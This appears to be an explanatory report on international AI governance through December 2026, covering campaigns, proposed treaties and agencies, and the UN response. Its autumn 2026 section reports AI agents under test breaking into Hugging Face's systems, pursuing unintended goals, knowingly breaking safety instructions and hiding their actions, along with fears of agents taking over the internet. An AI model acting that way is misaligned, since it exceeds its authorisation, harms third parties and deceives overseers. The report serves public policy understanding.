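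Many people without such interests, including academics and retired officials, have issued the same warnings, and a self-interested warning can still be true. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction caused the rush of investment in AI. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment and the resulting speed of development increased worry about extinction.

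The companies' political spending suggests that they don't want strict rules. García Martínez cites plans by Silicon Valley companies and investors to spend up to $200 million before the 2026 midterm elections against politicians they considered too unfriendly to AI development. In Britain, lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. That comparison overstates the imbalance because ControlAI concentrates on ordinary members of Parliament, and the records don't show what anyone asked for at the meetings.

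The suspicion is most useful when applied to particular requests. In May 2023, the company heads endorsed a sentence that required nothing of them. In September 2026, Altman and Amodei made specific proposals at the UN, and governments can check, for example, whether only the largest companies could afford to meet a common testing standard.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They and other critics argue that attention is limited, so the time politicians spend on extinction is taken from problems such as biased algorithms. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be to be safely ignored. That argument justifies giving extinction some attention but doesn't settle how much.

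Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect on the public directly and found that catastrophic headlines did not reduce people's concern about present harms. Participants remained much more worried about those harms than about extinction. This is good evidence that one fear doesn't simply replace the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Parliaments have limited time for debate, so it is harder for them than for individuals to attend to both issues at once.

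In Britain, AI's present harms may have helped the campaign about its future ones. García Martínez reports that sexualised deepfakes led some politicians to doubt that existing laws were adequate and to try to understand AI better. This is one campaigner's impression, but it suggests that both kinds of concern can bring the same politicians to a meeting.

The objection is stronger internationally. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy people in the global North have made extinction the central risk while ignoring existing suffering elsewhere, and gives misinformation in Kenya as an example. Governments in poorer countries might reasonably hesitate to join an agreement that dealt only with extinction. The red lines organisers offered a broader list of possible prohibitions, including mass surveillance and the sexual exploitation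 of children. This makes it easier for more countries to take part but gives them more to disagree about.

### A few donors

Some of these campaigns share a backer. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune (2023), and Particle.news' *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Urge Binding Controls on Frontier AI* names him as a backer of ControlAI. The institute also funds the publisher of Transformer, as the outlet disclosed in its coverage of the superintelligence statement. Several organisations and a news outlet that seem to raise the alarm separately may therefore depend partly on money from the same few people.

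The public's worry is still real, since pollsters with no link to these donors find it too. The donors also didn't have to pay Nobel laureates to sign. They more likely influence which demands get a professional campaign. The public supports many other AI policies, but a donor who fears extinction will naturally pay people to promote a ban on superintelligence.

Groups with large memberships could make the movement less dependent on such donors. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the union National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement among the partners in the American protest of October 2026. These groups can reach many voters whom AI campaigners cannot, but most of those voters are American, and the groups demanded a domestic freeze from Congress.

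## Which international arrangements have been proposed?

Politicians, researchers and campaigners have proposed at least seven designs for governing AI internationally. They range from a panel of scientists who report on the evidence to a treaty that would stop companies and governments from building superintelligence. By December 2026, governments had set up a scientific panel and signed a treaty on AI and human rights. Neither limits how powerful AI systems can be, and the stricter designs were still proposals.

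### A scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and serve as individuals, not as delegates of a government or a company, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He wants them to replace hype and fear with shared evidence, according to UN India.

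The model for the AI panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which dates from 1988. It does no new research, but reviews thousands of published studies and states how sure scientists are of each finding. Government delegates must then approve a summary line by line, which makes it hard for their governments to dispute the science afterwards. But a full round of reports takes roughly six years, and a report on AI that took so long would describe obsolete systems. The AI panel therefore reports every year and publishes short briefs in between. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that one brief, from November 2026, recommended that countries test AI systems in their own languages, because many systems perform worse and can be less safe outside the major languages. This approach makes the panel faster and more independent, but no government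 has endorsed its findings.

A state gives up almost nothing by supporting the panel, since it doesn't have to act on anything the members write. The panel also has no power to demand documents from AI companies, whose staff often see new dangers long before anyone publishes a study of them.

According to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, the panel warned in June 2026 that AI could do catastrophic damage by itself or in the hands of people who misuse it. Its preliminary report followed in July. Guterres highlighted the report's warnings about the speed of AI, the concentration of power and the spread of convincing lies. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) emphasised human rights violations, harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. Their organisation had proposed an international panel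 to the UN and has long campaigned on human rights. The report is broad enough to give almost every government something to cite, but it doesn't identify which danger to deal with first.

The panel presents its reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The General Assembly set it up as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice, according to the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. GDN Online noted that the first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was not meant to produce a treaty. Guterres said that 111 of the countries there, more than half of the UN's 193 members, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The next session will be in New York in 2027.

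### An inspection agency

In 2023, Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. In September 2026, a candidate to succeed Guterres called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

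Proposals differ in detail, but under most of them each member state would declare its large data centres and the specialised chips in them to the agency. The agency would compare these declarations with chip makers' sales records, satellite images and figures for electricity use, and send inspectors to count the chips. The inspectors would then check what the chips were being used for, for example whether a company was training a model above an agreed size. They might also test finished models for dangerous abilities. If they found a violation, or a state refused them entry, the agency would report it to the other members or to the UN Security Council.

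An international AI inspection agency would require states to let foreign inspectors into buildings that hold some of their most valuable commercial and military secrets. Many governments already accept this for nuclear sites, but the IAEA's full inspections apply to countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons, not to the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which include the United States and China. An AI agency would need to start with those two countries because they have the most advanced systems, so the strongest states would have to accept inspections that now fall mostly on weaker ones.

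Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, considers an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) unlikely for technical reasons. He told Lenta.ru (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026) that verification is practically impossible because the most advanced work may be secret and because AI has huge numbers of users, spreads quickly, has both civilian and military uses, and can be built into many other systems.

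His objection is strong against an agency that tried to control how people use AI. Anyone who has downloaded a model can copy it and run it privately, and no agency could search every computer. The objection is weaker against an agency that only monitored the training of the largest models. Training them takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can make, and enough electricity to be hard to hide. The IAEA similarly tracks uranium and plutonium rather than trying to restrict knowledge of physics.

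Inspectors would learn less from counting AI chips than from measuring uranium, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or run an ordinary chatbot. They would therefore need a way to check what a data centre has computed without copying the company's secrets, and no state has yet accepted a method of doing this. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so an agency would have to watch smaller and smaller sites.

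The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggests that an agency can be useful before it has strong powers. It began with modest powers, and its inspections became much more extensive after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. An AI agency could similarly begin with voluntary visits, but by December 2026 governments had not begun to create one.

### A joint laboratory

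Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want states to build advanced AI together. CERN's member states fund it according to national income and share the results. An AI version would buy its own chips, hire researchers from all its members and develop models under joint control.

The proposal has two versions with very different effects. In the milder version, the laboratory would work alongside companies and national programmes, perhaps concentrating on safety research or on uses that companies neglect. European AI researchers have promoted something like this since 2018, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, cited CERN as a model for shared AI computing in 2025. Members would have to contribute only money, but the arrangement would not require anyone else to slow down.

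In the stricter version, members would forbid all other work on the most advanced systems, giving the joint laboratory a monopoly. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and several colleagues proposed such a laboratory in a 2024 plan. A monopoly would end the race among members, but governments would have to close or take over their own companies' leading programmes. They would still need inspectors to check for secret rivals.

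Cost is a serious obstacle to both. Guterres said in July 2026 that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, which is around 300 times CERN's yearly budget. A laboratory with CERN's budget could do useful safety research but could not train models that compete with the leading companies' models.

CERN also publishes its results, which it can do because particle collisions are not useful as weapons. A laboratory building the world's most capable AI would have to keep its models secret, including from some of the public that paid for them, and its members would have to agree on who could use them. The United States and China might find it easier to inspect each other's data centres than to share one.

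No group of states had founded such a laboratory by December 2026. Recent plans for shared computing are much more modest. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants in a November summit in Barbados proposed regional pools of chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. According to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), South Korea's president has announced a global AI hub for development banks, industry and academia, and French President Emmanuel Macron wants every region to develop its own computing power and models. These plans would spread AI to more countries, but they would not put the most powerful systems under common control.

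### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

A treaty of red lines would forbid particular uses or behaviours of AI, such as mass surveillance or systems that copy themselves without permission, while a ban on superintelligence would forbid creating a type of system, whatever its intended use. The two need different kinds of checking. Mass surveillance leaves victims and witnesses, so outsiders can often detect it after it has begun. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence fear that the first violation could leave no chance to respond, so they need to detect preparations to build such a system.

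More than 70 organisations signed the 2025 call for red lines, including both Taiwan AI Labs and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, according to CoinGeek. Legal scholars in Germany had already circulated the Munich draft, a proposed convention that would prohibit mass surveillance by AI and lethal autonomous weapons. Governments have made the most progress on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of experts has discussed them for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but on 24 November 2026 Guterres was still urging states to launch negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

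One of the most detailed drafts of a ban on superintelligence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has warned about the technology for over two decades. Aaron Scher and three colleagues published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its main clauses set out what states would have to do under a ban.

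Under one proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone in their territory build it. The proposal starts with the two strongest AI powers on the grounds that a ban without either would fail.

Nobody has a reliable test for how close a system is to superintelligence, so the draft limits the computation used in training. Companies could not use more than 10^24 operations to train a model, and they would have to declare any training that used between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and accept monitoring of it. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the limit, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Companies therefore could not train another GPT-4 from scratch by the same methods, but they could keep running existing models.

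**Chips.** Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard AI chip of 2023, would have to keep it at a site supervised by the coalition. The limit is this low so that any cluster small enough to escape supervision would be too small to be useful. One H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and developers get perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. A hidden cluster of 1,600 would need only 18 days. The drawback of such a low limit is that it would also regulate many universities and ordinary firms.

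**Research.** Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Without this clause, researchers could find more efficient methods until 10^24 operations were enough to train a dangerous system. This is probably the hardest clause for a democracy to accept, because the state would have to forbid scientists from investigating and publishing certain ideas. New ideas are also far easier to hide than data centres, which would make the ban hard to enforce.

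The coalition would check compliance by tracking chips from the factory onwards and inspecting the supervised sites. Members could ask for inspections elsewhere if they suspected a violation. They would also protect whistleblowers and use their own intelligence services.

**Enforcement.** If a country seemed about to build superintelligence, members of the agreement could respond with trade restrictions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military force against its AI hardware. This would apply even to countries that had never joined. Supporters argue that a ban would be worthless if any state could escape it by staying out. Critics can reply that a false alarm could then start a war.

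Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would prevent superintelligence if states adopted it at once, but they concede that progress in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not exist. The limit on computation is also only a rough proxy for how dangerous a model is, because it would block large models that are harmless and could miss a small but dangerous one.

No government has enacted a ban on superintelligence, and states were not negotiating one in December 2026. The nearest steps were national bills. In September 2026 the MP Alex Sobel introduced one in Britain to prohibit superintelligence, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced one in the United States. Even if both passed, they would bind only those two countries and leave China free to continue development.

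### Guterres's risk management framework

Guterres has asked for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, which would commit states to common ways of finding and reducing the dangers of advanced AI. This would be less drastic than a ban but more demanding than a scientific panel. On 16 September 2026, he argued that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He first called for work towards the framework at the General Assembly on 22 September, and repeated the request in more detail on 23 November.

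The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not do this alone. States would first agree on which dangers to look for and how to measure them. Evaluators would then test each advanced model by the same methods, and developers would have to add safeguards to any model that showed a dangerous ability. Companies or governments would also report serious incidents and near misses so that other countries could learn from them, just as airlines and aviation authorities already share accident reports.

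Common safety tests could help even countries with no AI industry. A small state that wants to know whether a model is safe usually has to rely on the company that sells it. If every developer had to publish results from the same tests, the state's officials could compare models without building their own laboratory. Larger states could no longer attract companies by offering weaker tests.

Reports of the November speech differ on how much Guterres wanted and how soon. In the UN's account, which allAfrica carried, he asked states to "begin discussions" on the framework. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes him asking them to "develop within the next year" a framework that is "globally inclusive and principles-based". States could easily begin discussions within a year, but finishing a framework with real oversight in that time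 would be very fast. The Council of Europe took about five years to prepare its AI convention among a smaller and more like-minded group.

The oversight is also the least defined part. Guterres said that it should be independent and credible, but his list of elements doesn't specify who would carry it out, who would pay for it or whether the overseers could enter a company's premises. The framework will resemble the inspection agency if overseers can test a model before its release and publish the results without permission, but it will be a more organised version of today's voluntary promises if they only review reports that governments choose to submit. The term "principles-based" suggests the weaker version, because states usually use it for general aims that each country carries out in its own way.

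Guterres wants to build on existing institutions, with the scientific panel providing evidence and the Global Dialogue providing a place to negotiate. Rebecca Finlay, who helped lead the Dialogue's work on safe AI, makes a similar case in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), arguing that the world already has the roadmap for dealing with AI risks. Using existing institutions would save time, but governments designed the Dialogue for discussion, and some may refuse to let it become a negotiation.

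The framework is still only a request, because states have not started work on a text. At the General Assembly in September, Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Global Times reported. The framework is also losing its main sponsor, Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December 2026. As of late November, the UN had not selected his successor. Guterres said he would advise that person to treat control of AI as necessary.

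### Standards agreed in a smaller group

On 22 September 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wants G20 members to agree on common principles and standards that would provide the transparency and access needed to keep AI development safe, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). Stanciuc reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) that Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, and smaller groups can often negotiate faster.

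By the end of November the plan had been named the Manchester Compact. Its signatories would support incident reporting, independent safety checks and people's ability to intervene in advanced AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Much of this overlaps with Guterres's framework, so the main difference is who would agree to it.

In the G20, officials from each member negotiate a text over the year, and leaders endorse it by consensus at a summit. The text is not legally binding, the group has no permanent staff to check on its members, and the presidency moves to another country every year. States therefore give up very little. The G20 already endorsed non-binding AI principles in 2019, so a new set would need to add something, such as independent checks, to count as an advance.

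The G20's great attraction is that the United States and China both belong to it, but because it works by consensus, either can block a text. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the presidency gives Britain a chance to lead on preventing loss of control over AI, but that it needs the support of both countries. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, says that Burnham has to reconcile American reservations with Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies, and that he faces disagreements at home and a very tight timetable. The bilateral talks that Washington and Beijing began in 2026 could help him or make the G20 seem unnecessary.

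The plan may also delay British law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government intends to seek international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. A government can reasonably want to avoid rules that conflict with a later agreement, but if the G20 fails to agree, Britons who wanted both national and international rules could end up with neither.

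France assembled a different group, including companies, to sign the Paris Call, which it launched on 9 November 2026. The signatories commit themselves to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) also describes results on transparency, incident reporting and verification as urgent. The signatories want to build on earlier voluntary promises, such as companies' safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. The Dutch government published the text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) and classed it as a diplomatic statement, not a treaty.

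By 23 November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised to have ways of shutting their systems down. CeSIA, a French AI safety group that helped organise the call for red lines, complained that the text lacked means of enforcement. That criticism is fair as long as a company can break its promise without penalty.

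Macron argued in November that companies should be barred from selling their products in a market until they accept the principles. States without a leading AI company could also do this, since they would be regulating what they buy. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, similarly wants a right to cut off a model in an emergency to be a condition of sale. Such conditions would work best in a large market such as the European Union, because a company might leave a small one. Neither measure would stop a company from training a dangerous model and using it only internally.

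### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its experts began studying the idea in 2019, and the treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Signatories include the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel, Ukraine and Uruguay, but China has not signed.

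The convention requires states that ratify it to make sure their own laws protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system. For example, a public authority that uses AI to decide who receives a benefit must assess the system's risks. People whose rights the system significantly affects must have enough information to challenge the decision and somewhere to complain. Each state must also have independent oversight at home and report to a Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the treaty's members, but there are no international inspectors.

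One clause of the convention requires each state to consider whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. Each state decides for itself, so the convention creates no common red lines, but campaigners can cite the state's legal duty to consider the question.

The convention does much less about advanced AI. It leaves out national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, the stage at which a company would be training a dangerous new model. It fully covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each state may choose how to deal with the risks from other companies. These gaps made it easier for governments with different laws to sign, but they would also let a state comply fully while one of its companies built superintelligence.

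The convention comes into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it.

### The designs side by side

The table lists the Global Dialogue and the Paris Call separately because their tasks and members differ from those of the scientific panel and the G20.

| Arrangement | Task | Legal force | Verification | Status in December 2026 |
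|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Reports on evidence | None | None | At work; preliminary report in July 2026 |
| Global Dialogue | Brings all states together to discuss AI | None | None | Met in July 2026; meets again in 2027 |
| Inspection agency | Checks data centres and models | Binding, if states gave it inspection rights by treaty | On-site inspections and chip records | Proposal |
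| Joint laboratory | Builds or studies advanced AI together | Probably a founding treaty | None in the mild version; needed in the strict one | Proposal |
| Red lines treaty | Forbids certain uses and behaviours | Binding | Undecided | Campaign demand; expert talks on autonomous weapons only |
| Superintelligence ban (Scher and colleagues' draft) | Stops large-scale training and some research | Binding | Chip tracking, inspections, intelligence | Published draft; no negotiations |
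| Guterres's framework | Sets common tests and safeguards | Undecided | Independent oversight, not yet defined | Request to UN member states |
| Manchester Compact (G20) | Sets common principles and standards | None | Independent safety checks proposed | British plan for 2027 |
| Paris Call | Commits states and companies to common evaluation | None | Promised but not yet set up | Signed by 18 leaders of states and governments and 11 AI leaders |
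| Council of Europe convention | Protects rights where AI is used | Binding after ratification | National oversight and reports to other members | Open for signature since September 2024 |

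## What happened when alarm rose in autumn 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. By late September, the heads of both companies were addressing the UN Security Council, and 20 governments had asked UN members to consider a new international institution for AI. This episode is the best available test of whether alarm about advanced AI produces a demand for international governance, but it is imperfect because the break-in, warnings from inside AI companies and public worry all reached governments at about the same time.

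### From the break-in to the UN

The break-in hurt nobody, did little economic damage, and did not immediately lead to demands for international action. The two companies published accounts of it, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in late August. The main calls came in September, when people inside the industry were also issuing warnings.

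Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in autumn 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, reported a surge in public attention to AI risk. The center may not be a neutral source, since it has campaigned on that risk for years, but American polls from the month Coxon resigned also found many people following the news.

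On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan to slow AI development (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents more capable than those behind the break-in, with aims just as far from their developers' intentions, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

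The plan becomes less definite as it becomes more international. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Amodei warned that such limits would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, but only, in Amodei's words, "to the extent this is possible".

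Amodei did not want companies to stop training models. He thought the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. By 2026, he believed an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His main competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, publicly supported him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026).

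In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not take away developers' commercial advantage or the United States' lead. That assurance makes the plan easier to accept in Washington, but it gives China little reason to join.

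On 14 September, two days after the essay, the UN's human rights chief called for urgent action in a letter telling countries and leading AI companies that the technology posed "unprecedented risks". Member states had not agreed to anything, though some headlines attributed his call to the UN as a whole. Two days later, António Guterres, the secretary-general, said that isolated voluntary pauses would not solve the problem.

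### The scientific panel's brief

On 21 September, the UN's scientific panel released its first thematic brief, which was about the Hugging Face break-in. The panel published an unedited version in time for High-Level Week, when heads of state and government address the General Assembly.

In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio explained that loss of control can occur when an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, is capable of pursuing it, and operates in surroundings that allow it to do so. He said all three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel thought the obvious lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions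 and hide what they have done.

The panel was careful about what the incident proved. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. It makes no recommendations, but describes methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could adopt. News coverage left out some of this caution. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reported that the panel had warned of a "slight but real" potential for catastrophic harm, although the panel had given no probability.

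The brief also gave governments a reason to act together. Fear of AI doesn't explain why national rules would not be enough, but the panel argued that a failure in one place can spread across borders and that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to notice every pattern. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the Security Council's responsibility.

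In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected the established remedy of holding companies liable. They also asked why the panel chose this incident for its first brief, and criticised how little outsiders can see of its work.

The objection is partly fair. The panel did mention the cybersecurity failures, but it called the agents' behaviour the more serious concern. The disagreement also affects who should respond. If the main problem was a careless company, American courts and regulators could deal with much of it. But other countries have a stronger case for a say in how companies train and test agents if any developer's agents may acquire unintended goals and attack systems abroad.

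### Demands in New York

On the day the brief came out, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal on "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

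This was the most ambitious request that a group of governments made that week, although "explore" commits nobody to creating anything. The signatories were the president of the European Commission and the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Türkiye. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries a day later. The original list included none of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France).

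Guterres opened the General Assembly debate on 22 September with his last address to world leaders as secretary-general. He asked states to create the conditions for "the responsible pacing of AI" and said that machines must never make life-and-death decisions. Donald Trump spoke less than an hour later. He rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI and announced that AI's official name would now be "super intelligence". He said that the people now warning that AI will kill everyone had also predicted that global warming would do so within 12 years.

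Other leaders supported controls for different reasons. Emmanuel Macron of France wanted to protect children. Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine feared that AI would soon decide what happens on the battlefield. Alexander Stubb of Finland said that countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he preferred cooperation. Henry Hoffmann, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that both Guterres and Trump were pushing people to pick a side, and that the useful debate was about which mechanisms would give people control over powerful systems.

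As chair of the Security Council that month, France called a meeting of ministers on 23 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France argued that the subject falls within the Council's remit because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. The table lists what the four invited speakers requested, as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), and what Guterres and the governments said, as reported by ABC News, the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) and the Center on International Cooperation.

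| Speaker | Position at the Security Council |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN scientific panel | A common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing threats |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements that all states can support, ways to verify commitments, common tests, and notification of serious incidents |
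| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Global standards for disclosing incidents, full records of what agents did, and more open-source AI |
| António Guterres, UN | Cooperation between competitors to avoid a "race to the bottom on AI safety" |
| France | International regulation, as with atomic energy |
| Britain | A single set of global standards, pursued through the G20 |
| China | Freedom for each country to choose its technology, no rival technology blocs, and more open-source models |
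| United States | No new global governance structure; a share in the benefits of American AI for its allies |

All four invited speakers and the signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian appeal wanted countries to share information about AI incidents. This is a modest request, because a state can report an accident without letting inspectors into a data centre or slowing its companies down. The request also follows directly from the break-in, where a system that one company was testing harmed another company.

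Amodei's example of a narrow agreement was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Most governments could easily agree to this, because the Biological Weapons Convention already bans states from developing such weapons by any means. The agreement would add more if it also required AI companies to prevent their customers from using AI to make them.

None of the company heads asked the Council for a ban on superintelligence. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, but he didn't propose that an international body judge that evidence. Reuters quoted him as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

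Delangue, whose company was the victim in July, was the most sceptical of alarm. He argued that science fiction images and talking about AI as if it were human increase public fear, and that such stories should not drive decisions. He was more worried about a few companies and countries controlling powerful AI. Open-source models would spread that power, but they would also make it harder for an international body to control how people use AI. Delangue and the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, both favoured open-source AI, though Delangue spoke for a company that hosts open models and Fu for the country that develops many of the best ones.

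Campaigners wanted much more. Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, demanding licences for AI systems, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to work on AI that improves itself. He also wanted countries to exclude companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. He addressed these demands to "every country", so one of the best-known campaign groups was asking mainly for national laws, even in the week when the UN was most attentive to AI.

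The meeting was a briefing, where members heard the speakers and stated their positions. The United States and China can each veto a Council resolution, and their positions made one unlikely. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accepted international dialogue but said that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Fu warned against countries "banding together" in an exclusive group, which could describe some of the coalitions that formed afterwards.

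### From September to December

Governments that had signed the Finnish-Norwegian appeal in September continued to work together. When France launched the Paris Call on 9 November, the first six state signatories were France and five governments that had signed the appeal: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The declaration cites both the appeal and the Security Council meeting among the efforts that led to it, so the link between the September debates and the commitment made in the Paris Call is unusually clear.

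The Paris signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a shared public collection, which could include tests and results. This would help governments compare models, but each company or government could still decide that an awkward result was too sensitive to publish.

The Paris declaration does not commit its signatories to creating the international institution proposed in the September appeal. It relies instead on "competent national authorities" to oversee safety standards, with support from independent evaluators. The signatories took up the parts of the appeal that governments and companies could carry out themselves.

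Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. It was meant to narrow the gap between AI's growing risks and many countries' ability to deal with them, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). More than 250 people from governments, technology companies, AI safety organisations, universities and civil society took part, Xinhua reported in Chinese. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told them that a country that cannot understand and supervise AI systems cannot protect its people.

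The summit's main document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also asked for shared regional pools of chips for poorer countries and, according to Xinhua, urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control.

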